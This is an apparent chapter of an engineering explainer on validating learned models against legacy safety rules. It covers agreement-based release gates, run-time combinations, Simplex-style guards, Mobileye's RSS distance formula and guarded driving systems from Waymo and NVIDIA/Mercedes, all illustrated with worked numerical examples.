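A lottery may still be defensible in Allegheny County, because the grant money runs out however the county allocates it. The county could help everyone who is on both lists and draw lots for the remaining grants among people who are on only one. If each list had 88 such people a month, about 260 people from the model's list would win grants over six months and about 260 would not. If a fifth of the losers became homeless but only a tenth of the winners did, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Some people on the waiting list would miss a grant they would otherwise have received, and it would go to someone at higher predicted risk. Emergency braking and heart-attack alarms are not scarce in this way, so nobody could justify using a lottery to decide who gets the better system once the evidence favours one.

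## Agreement gates and rules kept as guards

A *release gate* is a condition the candidate must meet before the team gives it control. A *run-time gate* checks each decision after release and lets the candidate act only if a condition holds. Agreement with the rule can serve as either gate, but it causes different problems in each role.

### Four release gates

This table adds four invented candidates to the running example, in which the rule catches 800 of 1,200 real hazards and raises 200 false alarms.

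| Candidate | Overall agreement | Positive agreement | Hazards lost that the rule caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the rule | 100% | 100% | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Running example | 99.96% | 90% | 40 | 240 | 240 |
| Never wrong | 99.94% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never fires | 99.9% | 0% | 800 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Always fires | 0.1% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 998,800 |

The simplest gate is a threshold on overall agreement with the rule. A threshold of 99.9 per cent passes the candidate that never fires. Raising it to 99.95 per cent rejects that candidate but also rejects the one that is never wrong, because that one disagrees with the rule on all 600 of the rule's mistakes.

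A team can instead set thresholds by type and severity of case. The National Academies recommend this for accuracy, with much lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm, so that training cannot sacrifice rare cases to improve common ones. Agreement thresholds have the same advantage, but they still measure the candidate against the rule. If the rule handles the most severe cases badly, a candidate that copies its mistakes will pass and one that corrects them will fail. Adding more groups also makes a sound candidate more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent thresholds, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one.

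Another gate is a list of cases where the candidate must fire, and a single miss blocks the release. A candidate that always fires would pass, so the gate also needs a list of harmless cases where the candidate must stay silent. A good candidate can fail if engineers copy the list from the rule's past alarms without checking which were correct. ACAS X, for example, would fail a list copied from TCAS alerts if it correctly stayed silent on any of them. Even a list of only the rule's 800 real catches would block the candidate in the running example, which misses 40 of them but misses 160 fewer hazards than the rule overall. The list works best if it contains only cases where nobody would accept a miss.

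The fourth gate requires the candidate to do no worse than the rule on adjudicated outcomes. Of the gates, this one comes closest to testing what the team wants to know, but "no worse" needs a definition. If the gate compares misses and false alarms separately, the candidate in the running example fails because it raises 40 more false alarms than the rule. If the gate weighs the two together, the candidate passes unless a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss.

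A bad candidate can pass this gate when there is little data. Suppose the rule caught seven hazards that the candidate missed, and the candidate caught three that the rule missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur 34 per cent of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant. The gate should instead require evidence that the candidate is not worse by more than a stated margin, so that a candidate with too little data is not released.

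A must-fire list and a gate on outcomes work well together. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) proposes a similar pair for self-driving cars. The car must fail no more often than human drivers do, and however good its average is, its maker must also eliminate "unreasonable" risks and be open about where it draws the line. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* gives a baby lying on the road as an example that the car has to handle, and two simultaneous flat tyres as a reasonable risk.

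Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria, which the company applies before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicles. A separate governance structure guides the decision whether to deploy.

### Tuning a candidate to pass

The candidate was right in 260 of its 400 disagreements with the rule. To pass a gate that requires 99.98 per cent agreement, engineers might retrain it until only 200 disagreements are left. If retraining removes right and wrong answers in proportion, the candidate repeats 130 of the rule's errors that it used to correct and avoids 70 of its own, so its total errors rise from 480 to 540. Removing every disagreement would produce a copy of the rule, with 600 errors.

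If engineers instead adjudicated the disagreements first and repaired only the candidate's 140 mistakes, its errors would fall to 340 and its agreement would rise to 99.974 per cent, but it would still fail the gate.

A team can unintentionally select against corrections by training ten versions and picking the one that agrees most with the rule, or by moving the cut-off until the numbers match. Tuning for agreement makes sense when the new component is supposed to behave exactly like the old one, as GitHub's permissions code was.

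Repeated attempts weaken even a well-chosen gate. A candidate that misses 1 hazard in 100 has a 13 per cent chance of passing 200 must-fire tests without a miss. If engineers build ten equally bad versions and try each on a fresh set of 200 tests, the chance that at least one passes is 76 per cent. Reusing the same tests makes the results less independent, but lets the engineers fit the model to the tests.

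For this reason, the team should write down the thresholds, the number of attempts and the length of the observation period before the shadow run begins. The team should define the period by the number of rule firings rather than by weeks, since a quiet month may contain few emergencies. The National Academies also advise having a separate team verify the model with data it has specified and collected itself. The original team can still change a mistaken threshold if it records the reason and retests the candidate on cases that nobody has used.

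### Gates on each decision

After release, a team can combine the two components instead of choosing between them. The running example has four ways to decide when to act.

| Act when | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The rule fires | 400 | 200 |
| The candidate fires | 240 | 240 |
| Either fires | 200 | 300 |
| Both fire | 440 | 140 |

The best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad, the team should act when either component fires. If it is less than half as bad, the team should wait for both. Between those limits, the team should use the candidate alone. The rule alone is never the best of the four options.

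An agreement gate lets the candidate model act only when it agrees with the rule. If the system falls back to the rule whenever the two disagree, its yes-or-no decisions will be the same as if the rule were running alone.

The gate becomes useful if disagreements go to a person. A perfect reviewer of the 400 disagreements would reduce the totals to 200 misses and 140 false alarms. A reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time would leave 224 misses and 156 false alarms. At 65 per cent, the reviewer would make as many errors in total as the candidate alone. People may not review well. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, though they faced a steady stream of prompts. The team also has to decide what happens before the person answers. Holding the action works for a bank payment, which can wait an hour, but not for braking a car.

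Acting whenever any component raises an alarm produces more false alarms as components are added. Driving Vision News reports from the Mobileye talk that braking whenever a camera, a radar or a lidar triggers it triples the probability of unnecessary braking. This is approximately true if each sensor has the same small false-alarm rate *p* and the sensors rarely give false alarms at the same time, since 1 − (1 − p)³ is then close to 3p. In the running example, false alarms rise only from 200 to 300 because the two components have 140 false alarms in common.

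Mobileye's alternative combines a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The guardian checks the primary system's plan, and the car follows the fallback's plan if the guardian rejects it. This avoids a problem with voting on paths, where one component may choose left, another right and the third straight on. At least two of the three parts have to be wrong for the combination to fail. If each were wrong once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, that would happen about three times in a million. But Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to expect more failures than that.

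Quartz reported on a test drive of a Mercedes that used another kind of agreement gate. The car, running NVIDIA software, ran ten quick simulations of what might happen and committed to a move when eight of them agreed. Such agreement can show that the decision was not a close one. But if all ten simulations start from the same detections, and the cameras have missed a cyclist, all ten will omit the cyclist.

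### A simple controller behind a complex one

A rule can also remain as a *guard*, which lets the learned model control the system until the model is about to do something dangerous. The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

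A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, serves as a backup. The engineers work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. A switch hands control to the simple controller just before the machine would leave that region. The switch only has to predict whether the next state will be recoverable, not whether the complex controller's command is the best one or whether the two controllers agree.

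Suppose that a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second, and the simple controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance, v²/2a, is 25 metres. If the guard checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. With 28 metres left, the learned controller can stay in charge, because there will still be 26 metres at the next check. With 26 metres left, the guard has to brake immediately. (A real guard would also allow for acceleration between checks and for slippery roads.)

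An old safety rule does not automatically make a good guard. The rule from the beginning brakes when the obstacle is less than 1.5 seconds away. At 20 metres a second, as in this example, it fires at 30 metres, a little earlier than necessary. At 30 metres a second it fires at 45 metres, which is too late because the car needs 56 metres to stop. Engineers therefore have to recalculate a rule's limits before using it as a guard.

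#### Mobileye's formal rules

In 2017 Mobileye, then newly owned by Intel, published a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. According to Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017), the rules define a safe state, in which the car will not cause an accident even if others drive recklessly, and forbid any command that would leave it. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is:

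d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the following car's speed and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the following car accelerates at *a* for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*, while the car in front brakes at *B*. If both are travelling at 20 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8, the distance is about 40 metres. If we assume the following car brakes at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. The proof is only as reliable as these assumed values, and cautious values leave a gap that other drivers will move into.

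The guarantee also covers only the planning of the car's movements, so it does not apply when the car has failed to detect a pedestrian. For this reason, Mobileye treats perception and driving policy as separate sources of failure. In 2026 Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* listed a learned driving policy and mathematical safety models as parts of one system.

### What guards achieve and what they cost

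*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) provides an early measurement of a rule-based guard on a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. The guard checked each proposed path for physical feasibility, traffic violations and likely collisions. If the path failed, it generated simple alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed or stopping, and chose the safe one closest to the original.

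| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The guard prevented 95 per cent of the collisions, and the car then drove well enough to be tested in central San Francisco. But the guard also made the car more passive, so it went much slower than the recorded human driver and fell behind. Other vehicles in the simulation could slow down to avoid hitting it, so the results may not include rear-end collisions that a hesitant car would cause in real traffic.

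The planner on its own also crashed about once every 11 miles. A guard on a better planner has fewer crashes to prevent, but it may interfere unnecessarily just as often.

*Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from adding hand-written rules to a better model. The rules covered stalled movement, late braking and leaving the parking area, and they raised successful parking from 327 of 384 attempts to 375. The researchers had written the rules for failures they had already observed in the same simulated car park, and the rules used exact positions from the simulator. The 384 attempts were four repetitions of 96 combinations of parking space and starting position, so they provide less evidence than 384 different combinations would.

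Some guards intervene much more roughly than others. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulation when part of the driving system was faulty. A guard based on RSS braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, and could not keep the car moving in any test where an object stayed in front of it. A design that could switch to a third driving channel usually needed gentler braking.

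A guard with more information about the situation can intervene more gently, but that information may have to come from the model it is guarding. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer used lane information from the learned layer to identify some falsely detected obstacles as outside the car's lane, and it often released the accelerator where a comparison design made an emergency stop. The safety layer also sent warnings back to the planner. When these came early enough for the planner to change course, the simulated car completed 29 of 39 runs. In another simulator, where the planner reacted late or not at all, every run ended early.

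A guard is less independent when it relies on the driving model's own information about the scene. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. It can be attached without retraining to any driving model that exposes its scene signals, but if those signals omit a pedestrian, the rules can't take that pedestrian into account.

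### Dual systems on the road

The new Mercedes CLA uses a learned system for ordinary driving. NVIDIA, which developed the software with Mercedes, says a "parallel classical safety stack" runs beside it. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*, chief executive Jensen Huang explained at the CES trade show in January 2026 that an evaluator switches to the "simpler, safer guardrail system" when it is not very confident about a situation.

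This differs from Simplex if low confidence triggers the switch, because a model can be confident and wrong. The National Academies require such estimates to be calibrated, so that predictions made with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time. They also warn that novelty detectors are never perfect. A network learns only the features it needed in training, so it may not detect what is new about an unfamiliar vehicle. Switching when confidence is low can handle situations that the system recognises as difficult, but a check on distance and speed is still necessary for those it does not.

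By October 2026 the system was on sale in China and North America, and Mercedes was preparing to introduce it in Germany. In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco found the car cautious on an earlier drive in California, waiting longer than necessary and leaving gaps unused. In Berlin it needed no manual intervention, but it once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve. The driver must still supervise the system constantly, which provides another guard. NVIDIA plans to use the same combination of learned and classical systems in a future S-Class that would drive without constant supervision.

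*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a separate validation layer on board Waymo's driverless cars that verifies the paths produced by the learned driver. Waymo's main learned model also supplies signals to this layer, so the check is probably not fully independent. Waymo reports more than 100 million autonomous miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence for the safety of the whole system, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributes.

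The most useful figures here would be how often the guard overrides the learned driver and how often it is right to do so, but neither Waymo's account nor NVIDIA's includes them. In the running example, a rule kept as a guard that can only add alarms would override the candidate 100 times in a million decisions, and 40 of those overrides would be right and 60 wrong.

### The case for and against removing the rule

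The best reason to keep the rule is that engineers know its limits. They can calculate when it will fire, even in situations no training set contained, and they can fall back on it within seconds if the model fails. A rule also costs little to run and can reveal problems in the data, as HSBC's old monitoring rules did when transactions went missing.

But keeping the rule also keeps its errors. In the running example, its 60 extra false alarms return as soon as it can act alone. Aviation is a more extreme case. If engineers had kept TCAS as a guard that could issue its own alerts, every TCAS alert would have come back, erasing the halving of alerts that ACAS X achieved in simulation. TCAS would also have interrupted ACAS X when waiting was better.

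Rules also need upkeep. Somebody has to update their thresholds when sensors, customers or treatments change, and test how they interact with each new version of the model. Shankar and colleagues heard from engineers who no longer knew why their filters had particular thresholds. Teams keep a rule as a guard because they know its limits, and they lose that reason when nobody understands the rule.

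The strength of each argument depends on the harm. For emergency braking, where a miss can kill and the guard can wait until the last moment, a narrow guard is worth some unnecessary stops. For card payments under $50, it may be cheaper to retire the rule and accept a few more fraudulent payments. Between these extremes, a team can keep only the useful part of a rule. If 30 of the 40 hazards that only the rule caught involved patients on beta-blockers, but few of its false alarms did, the hospital could keep the blood-pressure alarm for those patients and retire it for the rest. It would need to confirm the pattern on new cases, because it found the pattern by searching the old ones.

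### After the rule is gone

Engineers should keep the must-fire tests, and the reason for each one, after they remove the rule. Otherwise a later version of the model can lose a protection that everyone has forgotten about. They can also keep the rule's code for offline comparisons, where it can't affect the live system.

The team also needs to be able to switch back to the old rule. This requires keeping the rule's code, its data feeds, up-to-date thresholds and staff who know how to respond to its alarms. The team should practise the switch before an emergency requires it. Software cannot reverse every change. For example, Tesla could not restore radar measurements to a car it had built without radar.

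Monitoring becomes harder without a second answer to compare, but the firing rate gives a rough check. If a candidate normally fires 1,200 times in a million decisions, chance alone will typically move the total by about 35 either way, so a total below 1,100 or above 1,300 is worth investigating. The limits have to be wider if cases come in clusters, as frauds do. The total can also stay steady while the model flags different cases, so the team still needs to adjudicate a sample of flagged cases and plant known hazards where this is safe.

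To fill a gap in the original evidence, the team can reverse the shadow run for a while, letting the model act and only recording the rule's answers. In the payments example, the 100 payments that only the rule blocked now go through, and within about two months chargebacks will show that 40 of them were fraudulent. The company can no longer see the outcomes of the 300 payments that only the model blocks, so it has to let a few of those through at random.
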